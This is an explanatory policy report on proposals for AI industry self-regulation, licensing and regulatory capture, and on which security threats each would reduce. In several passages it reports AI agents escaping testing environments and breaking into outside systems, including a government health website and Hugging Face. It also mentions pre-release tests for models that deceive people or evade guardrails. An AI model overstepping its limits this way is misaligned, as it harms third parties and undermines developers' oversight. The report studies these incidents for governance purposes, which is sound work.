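# Industry self-regulation, licensing and regulatory capture: would they reduce AI security threats?

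## What is proposed and which threats it is meant to reduce

A small number of companies, known as frontier developers, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Their chief executives have all asked for rules on their own most powerful products. *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026) reported that all three had put a proposal in writing by July 2026. Under all three proposals, outsiders would test frontier models before public release, and some body could limit access to a model it found too dangerous. The proposals differed on whether the government should have the final say.

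Some critics suspect that the big developers support certification because it would shut out competitors. The big developers already employ the lawyers, security teams and government-relations staff that the process requires, while most start-ups and open-source projects do not. Other critics doubt that the rules would stop anyone who wants to do harm. These complaints are separate, since whether a rule shuts out competitors does not determine whether it prevents attacks.

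### Four terms

Self-regulation means rules that an industry writes and applies to itself, with or without government supervision. For example, the American film studios' trade association runs the age-rating system for films, and no law requires film-makers to use it. Some industries go further and set up a self-regulatory organization, which makes rules for its members and can discipline them. The AI proposals mostly copy one of these, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), FINRA writes and enforces rules for Wall Street, monitors each day's trading for manipulation, licenses securities professionals and resolves disputes. It is a private non-profit funded by members' fees, and it answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

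Licensing AI means making it illegal to train or release certain models without first getting permission from an authority. Similarly, people may not legally drive until the state has examined them and issued a licence, which it can revoke.

A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit output, prices, innovation or entry instead of competing, as when all the petrol stations in a town agree on one price. Some AI developers now favour a pacing agreement, under which they would all slow the development of more capable models. The word "cartel" entered the AI debate because this would be an agreement among competitors to hold back a product, whatever its purpose.

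Regulatory capture is industry influence that makes rules, or their enforcement, serve private interests at the public's expense. For example, a city's taxi owners might persuade the taxi commission to issue no new permits. This creates a barrier to entry, which is a cost or rule that newcomers must overcome and that protects existing firms. If the owners instead persuade the commission to stop checking brakes, that is corrosive capture, which weakens regulation rather than using it to exclude rivals. Both harm passengers, but only the lack of brake checks puts them in physical danger, so the distinction matters when assessing security.

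### How the proposals arrived

- May 2023: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a US Senate committee an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems, as PBS reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023).
- June 2026: a presidential order set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share models with federal evaluators and, as Koonin (2026) notes in *Regulating AI Development*, expressly ruled out any reading of it as a licensing power.
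- 14 July 2026: Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier models, which he hoped to see at work before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).
- 12 September 2026: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development in "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).
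- 13 September 2026: Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, published a post on who should write the rules, having accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.
- 24 September 2026: The Information, in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, reported that the three companies would set up a standards body by themselves, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027.
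- 10 November 2026: Australia's government announced that it would legislate security duties for frontier developers and create a regulator to enforce them, as the law firm Piper Alderman described in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).
- 18 November 2026: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations that the state, and not the companies, set baseline standards and hold the power to order a shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).
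- November 2026: Canada, France and several other governments signed a "Paris call for AI safety and security" with ten companies, among them OpenAI and Anthropic, while the United States, China, Google and Meta stayed out, as BetaKit reported in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.
- Late 2026: the Ditchley Foundation, a British convener of policy meetings, published ten principles for responsible AI with Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic in attendance, as WSOC-TV reported in *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*.

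The three companies had apparently not launched their standards body by early December 2026. Congress had passed nothing either, although *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists many bills and frameworks for the members elected in November to consider.

### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

Two questions sort these proposals: who writes the rules, and who can punish a company that breaks them.

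| Regime | Who writes the rules | Who enforces them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company alone | The developer | The developer | OpenAI's usage policies |
| Industry body | Member companies jointly | The body, so far as its members give it powers | The reported Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
| Industry body under a government supervisor | The body, subject to official oversight | The body, with the supervisor behind it | FINRA; Hassabis's proposal |
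| Government licence | A legislature or agency | An agency that can refuse or withdraw permission | Altman's 2023 proposal |

At the top of the table, a company judges its own conduct. Altman's (2023) written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* described how this worked at OpenAI. The company tested and improved GPT-4 for more than six months before release, invited outside experts to probe it, wrote policies against uses such as malware and fraud, and policed its users with automated detection and human reviewers. These may have been good practices, but OpenAI was free to change them. US federal policy still relies mostly on commitments of this kind, as the lawyer Jonathan Tam explains in *United States*, though California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026.

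The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would move rule-writing from individual companies to a group. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays reports that its rules would cover pre-release tests, the disclosure of safety incidents and the approval of outside auditors. No one has yet said what it could do to a member that ignored them. By the same account, the companies first wanted federal oversight and dropped the idea when a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. If so, the plan lacks a federal supervisor more because of that failure than because of what the companies preferred.

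With a supervisor in place, the plan would resemble the one in Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Industry would pay most of the cost. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, a model would have to pass the body's tests before anyone could deploy it in the United States. This second stage would in effect be a licence, because a company could not sell a model that had not passed. It would differ from a government licence only in who sets the tests.

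Licensing proposals differ in what they would control. Altman told the senators that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away, as quoted in Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. Amodei's model is the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block a release from the first day. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, requiring government authorization even to develop certain advanced models and prohibiting superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Representative Pramila Jayapal would license the company itself. Under her framework, which she has not introduced as a bill, any AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, with reapproval every ten years, according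 to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

One party can also write rules that another enforces, which the table does not show. Government enforcement is therefore poor evidence of who wrote the rules. The law firm Baker Botts reported in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that Anthropic has drafted a federal bill and shared it with members of Congress. If Congress passed that text unchanged, a government department would enforce rules that a regulated company wrote.

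### Five threats

"AI security" covers at least five different dangers, and the regimes reach them very unequally.

Misuse of hosted models is the easiest threat for rules to address. A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, so every request from a fraudster or a hacker passes through equipment the developer controls, and a rule about monitoring or cutting off users can be applied to the developer. Altman told the senators that one advantage of offering OpenAI's strongest models only through its own services is that the company can watch for misuse and act on it.

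Once a developer releases an open-weight model, it no longer controls how the model is used. It has published the weights, the trained parameters that make up the model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and train away its refusals without telling anyone. Koonin, a physicist and former US energy official, points out that people can copy such files in seconds and run them without producing any sign that an outsider could observe. A rule can still apply to the developer before release. Hassabis would test frontier open models from any country, but he would exempt every model below the frontier. A condition on access to the American market would also do little to control a file that a foreign developer gives away.

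Thieves can produce much the same result by stealing the weights of a closed model. A rule against this applies to the developer, the victim of the theft, and can require it to restrict who handles the weights, vet staff and keep logs. OpenAI said in 2023 that it was doing roughly this, and at the time it shared the weights of its most powerful models with no outside company except Microsoft. Once a thief has the weights, the developer can no longer monitor how that copy is used or switch it off.

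In the fourth case, the danger comes from the developer itself, even if nobody outside the company intends harm. Developers run AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line, and some of these agents have done things that nobody authorized. Random Lengths News refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. One OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website. The developer also holds most of the evidence about this danger.

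The last category is ordinary attacks that need no advanced AI, such as sending a fake invoice or exploiting a reused password or an unpatched server. These attacks don't involve frontier developers, so rules for frontier models would not reduce them, whoever wrote the rules.

### When authorship matters

Who writes a rule can change a threat only if the threat passes through someone the rule binds, another author would have written a materially different rule, and somebody enforces it. Regulatory capture is therefore irrelevant to attacks that never involve anyone the rule binds. Authorship also makes no difference when every plausible author would write the same text, even if the rule works very well. Meeting all three conditions does not ensure that a rule reduces the threat, since an enforced rule can still be a bad one.

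Koonin argues that bank supervision works because banks need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI company that disliked its supervisor could relocate or publish its model. This is partly right. A company that moves abroad still wants American customers, so a rule tied to market access would still apply to it, but not to a developer that gives its weights away and wants no American revenue. Koonin adds that "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice" for a determined actor, which seems true of adapting a published model but much less true of training a new one at the frontier.

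Rules written by industry should be judged against the realistic alternative. They look weak next to what an ideal regulator would write, but in Washington the actual alternative may be no binding rule at all. In that case, an industry-written rule could be an improvement even if it suits the companies that wrote it.

A rule could require developers to report when one of their agents breaks into someone else's computers. The Australian case is a useful test of such a rule, because the government there called the incident unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure of it inadequate. The rule would bind the developer, which runs the agent and can keep a record of what it did. If a hobbyist's copy of an open-weight model had done the same thing, the rule would not have led to a report, because no developer would have been running the agent.

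Another author would probably have written a different rule, mainly because of how it defined an incident. Anthropic's draft bill would make developers report "major safety incidents" to the Department of Commerce and give outside evaluators 72 hours to report certain imminent risks. The review that followed the Australian incident recommended that the government consider compulsory, time-limited reporting of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents, along with protections to encourage reports of near misses. The entry into the health website plainly falls under the Australian wording, but whether it falls under Anthropic's depends on what "major" means. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws on incident reporting, so a developer's text could displace a stricter public one. However, the draft borrows language from California's statutes, which suggests that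 the gap between the developer's rule and public ones is smaller than their authorship would imply.

Enforcement is the weakest part of the example. Australia has promised a regulator and "significant penalties" but has not published a draft law or a starting date. California has a reporting duty in force, and New York's frontier AI law takes effect in January 2027. The signatories of the Paris call promised early warnings, but the text is non-binding. In *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that without regulators to follow up "it will never work". The declaration is too new to support so harsh a judgment, though a company that breaks its promise under it seems to risk little beyond embarrassment.

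A reporting requirement, even if well enforced, applies only after a break-in. In the Australian case, the website's operators could have learned sooner from a report how the agent got in, and other agencies running similar systems could have been warned.

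## How an industry self-regulator would work

Two designs for an industry body are detailed enough to examine. Hassabis published one in July 2026. The other is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information in September. OpenAI said publicly on 15 September that it was working on a standards body, The Straits Times reported. One news aggregator has since claimed that SAFA formally launched, but this is unconfirmed. It is therefore safer, as of December 2026, to treat SAFA as a plan, parts of which may have changed since September.

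In July, the Trump administration was considering creating such a body itself, an independent regulator that would vet AI models with input from industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The draft White House order stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it, Li (李) wrote in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, citing The Information. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

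The industry also has a joint body already, the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded. The Forum's *Our purpose* describes it as a vehicle for discussion and action across companies. According to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026), every major developer except Musk's xAI belonged to the Forum in April 2026, but membership is voluntary and the Forum has no legal authority or government supervisor. SAFA would go further by taking a more direct part in testing. One person who had worked with the Forum was unimpressed and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a risk by founding another institution.

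### From membership to sanctions

The self-regulatory body Hassabis proposes would choose a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, and any organization whose model passed a threshold on them would join as a "Frontier Lab". He thinks developers would want the label for its prestige. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, but he did not say how many or who would appoint them.

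SAFA would set thresholds too, but its working group has not settled who may join or on what terms. Li reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round, but could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. A private body would probably need a developer's consent to apply its standards to them. Some people in the industry also worry that SAFA would become a barrier to entry and that open-source developers would struggle to get a say in its standards.

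The self-regulator would next write the standards. Hassabis would begin by encouraging developers to publish technical details of their models, maintain strong internal cybersecurity, vet key staff and fund safety research properly. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), SAFA's main role would be to turn its three founding companies' public safety commitments into practical benchmarks. This would be useful, because a promise to test for dangerous capabilities could mean a day's work or six months'. But the first standards would not have to require anything the companies don't already claim to do.

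Hassabis's proposal is most detailed on testing before release. Testers would measure what a model could do in areas such as hacking and biology, with help from federal agencies and the US National Labs. They would also check whether it tried to deceive people or get around its safety guardrails. Developers would help design these tests at first. Later, the body would write its own and keep them secret, since a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass. Hassabis suggests revising the tests every quarter or so and dropping those that have become too easy for models.

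SAFA would support outside testing, but the working group is still debating whether SAFA should run tests of its own. The Commerce Department already has a testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Some members doubt that CAISI has the resources for the job and want to supplement its work with more tests. Nobody has yet decided how SAFA and CAISI would divide the testing.

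Neither design solves three problems that any tester would face. Developers currently grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. A certificate also goes out of date when the developer changes the model. Finally, a body with early access to every frontier model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and if it held copies of the model weights, thieves would have one more place to steal them from.

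A review in the month before release would also miss whatever a developer's agents did earlier, during training and internal tests. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models and code, during a safety test.

Incident reporting would help here, and SAFA looks stronger on it than Hassabis's proposal. He would have developers work with the body on critical vulnerabilities found after release, but he proposed no general duty to report incidents. SAFA would write rules for reporting both safety and security incidents. The September accounts omit the details that would determine how strict these rules are: the deadline, the definition of an incident, and whether reports would go to the public, the government or only the other members.

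Both designs rely on outside auditors. Hassabis wants the body to work with the US government to encourage a market of them, and SAFA would certify which firms and individuals are qualified. A separate effort called Appia is writing the detailed criteria that such auditors would need. In OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the company says that these specifications would let third parties check whether a model or a piece of infrastructure conforms to a standard. Certification may come too late for the first round of audits. Six large companies have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and SAFA hoped to launch at about that time or early in 2027. They will probably have to choose their auditors before SAFA has certified anyone. (Whether an auditor can be independent of the company that pays it is a question for the section on safeguards.)

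Sanctions are the least developed part of both plans. Hassabis's only real penalty comes in his second stage, when a model that failed could not go on sale in the United States. A private body cannot ban a model from a national market by itself, so this penalty would need a law or a federal agency to enforce it. He also says the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers if things became serious enough, but he doesn't say what would happen to a developer that refused. SAFA's planners have not made any penalties public.

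### What FINRA has that SAFA lacks

Both plans borrow from FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, but much of FINRA's power comes from federal law. As Thomas explains, every brokerage firm and every registered representative must be a member to trade securities. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms on a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as that of its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It can examine a firm's operations, investigate suspected violations, and then fine the firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. Anyone it punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

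The SEC also has final authority over FINRA's rules. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A major revision goes through public comment and needs the SEC's approval in advance, which often takes a few months. The SEC requires a majority of FINRA's directors to come from outside the industry.

Self-regulation in American finance has still had serious failures. In the "odd-eighths" scandal of 1994, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market turned out to be avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which widened the gap between what buyers paid and what sellers received and so increased the dealers' profits. FINRA's predecessor both ran the market and was supposed to police it. The SEC responded by requiring more diverse boards, with seats for the public. Bernard Madoff later ran an enormous fraud from inside a regulated brokerage,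 after which FINRA created an office for whistleblowers. Critics still complain that FINRA is not transparent enough and that it has a conflict of interest in spending the fines it collects. The Council on Foreign Relations also worries that the public directors' own interests can shift over time and pull the board away from public priorities.

Thomas finds this history encouraging because a new body could learn from old mistakes. He reports that the SEC has compared self-regulation with other designs and consistently concluded that its expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh its weaknesses. Steele (2026) is more sceptical. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, he argues that self-regulatory organizations should have a narrow role and cannot replace public oversight. The two disagree less than it seems, since Thomas is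 defending self-regulation overseen by a federal agency. Neither gives much support to SAFA in its reported form, because the reforms that followed the odd-eighths scandal came from the supervisor, and SAFA would not have one.

### Why let the industry do it?

The best argument for an industry body is that the industry knows things outsiders don't. Much of what a regulator would need to know about training data, training methods and test results is either a trade secret or known only to the people who did the work. Rigid salary scales and hiring rules also make it hard for governments to hire those people. A body funded by industry fees can pay market wages.

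Another advantage is that an industry body could replace an outdated test in weeks. A law written for one generation of models may need substantial revision for the next, and legislatures rarely work fast enough to revise it in that time.

Developers also suffer when one of their rivals has an accident. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive cited the incident in calling for the whole industry to slow down. If one developer's agents caused a disaster, governments would hardly limit their response to that developer. This gives each company a reason to watch the others, and rivals are well qualified to find faults in each other's models. Musk has proposed that competing developers test one another's models before release, according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). The American nuclear industry set up a self-regulator for similar reasons after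 the Three Mile Island accident, and a later section discusses how well it worked.

### The free-rider problem

A developer can want every company to be careful without wanting to be careful itself. Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a model nearly ready and must decide whether to test it fully or cut the testing short. The invented figures below show each company's profit.

| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
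|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 5, B gets 13 |
| **A cuts testing** | A gets 13, B gets 5 | A gets 7, B gets 7 |

A company that cuts testing while its rival does not gets to market first and takes some of the rival's customers. If both cut testing, neither gets there first, and both pay for more accidents. If company B tests fully, company A earns 13 by cutting and 10 by testing. If B cuts, A earns 7 by cutting and 5 by testing. A therefore earns more by cutting whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both cut and earn 7 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had tested.

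A sanction can fix this if it costs a company more than the company gains by cutting, which in this example is at most 3. With a fine of 4, A would earn 9 by cutting while B tests and 3 by cutting while B cuts, so A does better by testing in both cases. The fine has to be larger if the body misses some violations. If it catches half of them, the fine must be above 6 to have the same effect on average.

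A voluntary body has trouble charging that much, because a member can resign instead of paying. Suppose membership is worth 2 to a developer, perhaps because some customers prefer members. The developer would resign rather than pay a fine above 2, and cutting would still earn it 11, against 10 for not cutting. This is the main reason compulsory membership matters so much to FINRA. It is also why a developer that stays outside SAFA is a problem for members, who would pay for testing while the outsider took their customers.

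The table covers only the two companies and leaves out the losses of others, such as a hospital or website that an agent breaks into. So even the good outcome, in which both companies test "fully", may involve less testing than the public would want, and a body made up of A and B would have little reason to ask for more.

### Meta's objection

Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination. According to ETV Bharat, Meta's position is that no single private or public entity should govern AI, and that each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products. Huang similarly said at a conference in September that safety is an engineering problem for companies to solve themselves, and that regulation could slow innovation.

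Zuckerberg also argues that AI developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. This implies that the table's 13, which A earns by cutting its testing while B tests, is too high. If lawsuits and lost customers reduced it by 4 on average, A would earn only 9 and would choose to test even without a sanction. OpenAI provided some evidence for his view in September, when it cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns without a regulator forcing it to.

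The argument works best for harms to a company's own customers, who can take their business elsewhere. It is weaker for break-ins by agents, since the victims, such as Hugging Face and the Australian government, were not acting as customers. Liability could give developers a reason to prevent these harms if courts made them pay for the full damage. But Thomas points out that a developer could not pay for a catastrophe, so it has little reason to worry about damage beyond what it can pay.

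Meta has a stronger case when it suspects that coordination might serve the companies involved. Amodei has asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that developers can agree on safety standards, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that this could look like "moat digging".

### How voluntary promises have held

Anthropic is the clearest case of a company abandoning a promise because of competition. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell short, but dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. In a statement that Thomas quotes, the company said it no longer made sense to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". A company that expects to end up with the 5 in the table would reason this way. Thomas goes too far when he says that the competitive structure left Anthropic "no choice",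 because it could have kept its word and accepted the competitive disadvantage. He adds that OpenAI responded to the same pressure by shortening its safety tests before release.

Companies still make promises on their own, however. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. A company gives up much less by granting access than by pausing, so this kind of promise may last. It would also let outsiders check whether companies were keeping their more demanding promises.

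The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a larger experiment of the same kind. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed it at the end of that month. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, the one-page accord commits them to "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's rejection of coordination. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court could enforce it.

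The accord does at least have deadlines, several of which the White House listed after a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will stop its models from getting into other systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they may never learn what the auditor found, because the published milestones do not require anyone to release the results.

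Signatories of the November Paris call promised more in some respects. BetaKit reports that, besides giving early warnings, the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, disclose their models' risks and shut systems down when things go wrong. Going by the table, a company will break a promise such as shutting down a profitable system if its rivals have not made the same promise, and Google and Meta did not sign.

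### A self-regulator with the law behind it

Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, proposed in the law and security publication Lawfare that the industry body be kept but membership made compulsory. Congress would create a new supervising agency, with the role the SEC has in finance, and the agency would recognize the Frontier Model Forum as the official self-regulator. Congress would also require every AI company above certain levels of computing power, revenue and research spending to join the Forum. Members' fees would fund it.

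The Forum would write the rules, and the agency could change or reject them. Thomas wants the agency to have this power partly for constitutional reasons, since American courts limit how far Congress can delegate government power to private bodies. The rules could set a minimum testing period, require outside audits, or make each developer spend a minimum share of its revenue on safety. A developer that broke the rules could face a fine, the suspension of its model or, in an extreme case, a ban on operating.

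He gives the example of a model that scores above a threshold on a test of biological risk. Its developer would have to run further safety tests and submit the results before release. If the results were inadequate, the developer would have to fix the problem or withhold the model. If it released the model anyway, the Forum could suspend the model and impose a fine with the force of federal law. If the Forum did nothing, the agency could sue.

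This would solve the problem of developers resigning, because a developer could leave only by giving up frontier AI or the American market. Its competitors would be covered by the same rules, so it would lose less by following them. Thomas also argues that established companies would gain little by writing rules to keep newcomers out, since a frontier model already costs billions of dollars to train and the cost of compliance is small by comparison. This argument is plausible for a company training its own model from scratch, but less convincing for a smaller company that has found a cheaper method, which is the kind of competitor an established developer would most like to keep out.

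The board is a weak point. Each member company would hold a seat, and Thomas expects about a dozen members. An independent majority, like FINRA's, would therefore require at least 13 directors who know frontier AI well and don't work for a developer. Thomas calls for "robust" independent representation but does not say how many seats that means. He would also borrow safety staff from the developers to help write the audit rules, which would bring in conflicts of interest as well as expertise. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the name Mark, he acknowledged that he had not yet specified many details of governance.

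His penalties would also work better on hosted models than on open-weight ones. A developer can switch off a hosted model within hours of a suspension order, but the order would not affect copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

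## How licensing would work and when licence holders become a cartel

A licensing law would require developers to get permission before training a model, whereas the industry body in Thomas's plan would act only after a developer broke a rule. Altman proposed licensing to Congress in 2023, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon supported it too, according to Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*.

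Altman wanted to license efforts "above a certain scale of capabilities", but developers often can't tell what a model is capable of until they have trained it. Researchers therefore looked for something they could measure beforehand, and they usually choose the amount of computing power used in training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) traces this approach to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) and a few other papers.

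### One model's path through a licence

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. The developer would need a licence under the most common threshold, which is 10^26 operations, or about five times what OpenAI used for GPT-4.

The threshold is the most disputed part of the scheme. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1-mini, a small model released by OpenAI in September 2024 and trained to reason at length before answering. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Such models also improve when they get more time to think about a question, and a training threshold doesn't count the computing power they use to do that. Training computation is also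 hard to measure, because a regulator would have to decide whether to include failed runs and the computing power used to generate artificial training data. Developers would also have a reason to stay just under the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models, such as those that spend more than a certain amount on AI research each year. This is easier to check and harder to avoid by redesigning a model, but it would miss a small company that had found a cheap way to build a dangerous one. Revenue is even easier to check, but a start-up can spend billions on training before it earns anything. Anthropic's June 2026 framework initially uses computing power to decide who is covered and eventually switches to capabilities, with the criteria reviewed at least once a year, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. That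 seems sensible, although the yearly review gives the industry a regular chance to lobby over the criteria.

The developer would next apply for permission to train. Belfield suggests that it submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the training run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants must. The safety case would describe what the developer expects the model to be capable of, how it will protect the weights from theft and how it plans to test the trained model. At first, independent assessors might only comment on the safety case. In time a regulator could refuse permission, as regulators already can for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

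Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published alongside Anthropic's framework, proposes that a qualified outside tester examine each model after training for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that presented an unacceptable risk. Amodei would limit this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism.

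By November, Amodei wanted the government to intervene earlier. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, his newer plan would require a risk assessment before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, and would let the government block either. This closes a gap in the June version, which would not have stopped a developer from running dangerous agents inside its own company.

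A licence would also carry conditions, which might require the developer to protect the weights to a set standard, publish a risk report every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. Anthropic's framework includes all three. The condition on protecting weights would have been demanding when Belfield wrote. He cites a five-level RAND scale and says that in 2024 no company met the third level, at which a developer can probably stop criminal gangs and its own disloyal employees.

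Someone then has to check that nobody is training a model in secret. Belfield proposes that the largest data centres regularly report to auditors how much their chips are in use. An auditor could also send a small mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an unreported training run would return the solution late, so the auditor would learn that it was busy but not what it was computing.

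A regulator unhappy with the results could order more tests or safeguards before resorting to refusal. Revoking the licence would be the last step. Belfield adds the penalty of barring a company that broke the rules from buying large numbers of advanced chips, which would hurt it even before a model existed.

### Where the United States stands

No American law requires any of this. In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to submit advanced models for federal review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners" (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Officials are to develop classified tests to determine which models the order covers. The order creates no licensing power, so developers can decline to submit their models.

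The same month, the administration nevertheless imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. It also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls, and a legal technology firm sued. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of June but said it "reserves the right to reevaluate". For a few weeks, Anthropic faced the most severe consequence of a licensing regime, but with no published threshold or test it could try to pass. People who oppose licensing because it gives officials too much discretion should compare it with controls like these as well as with a free market.

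Most of the bills in Congress would not require a licence. The most developed is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), it would make frontier developers publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent verification. The June draft it was based on set fines of up to $1 million a day. A company with revenue of $40 billion could break the rules all year for at most $365 million, less than 1% of its revenue, whereas being refused a licence would cost it everything it hoped to earn from the model.

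*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would set up a framework for testing models before deployment, and that a House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, deals with shutting down the most powerful systems. The Sanders and Casar bill is still the only one that would plainly require permission to develop a model.

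The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add audits of AI systems that help build new models. These changes would make the bill stricter, but it would still be a law about disclosure and checking.

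### What a licence costs a newcomer

Suppose, for illustration, that a licence costs $20 million a year in tests, audits, security staff and lawyers. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company with revenue of $40 billion, but 40% for one with revenue of $50 million. Both might pay about the same because the number of tests depends on what the model can do, not on how much its developer earns.

Measuring compliance costs against revenue overstates the burden on some newcomers. A start-up that had raised $2 billion to train a frontier model would spend only 1% of that, or $20 million, on its first year of compliance. Waiting for a licence could cost it more. If it spent $30 million a month on staff and rented chips, it would spend $90 million during a 90-day review with nothing to sell, while an established competitor would still be selling its previous model.

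The usual remedy is to exempt small companies, which solves the problem of cost for those that stay small. If the licence applied only above $500 million in revenue, the $50 million company would pay nothing. A company that grew past that threshold would pay 4% of its revenue, which is unpleasant but probably affordable.

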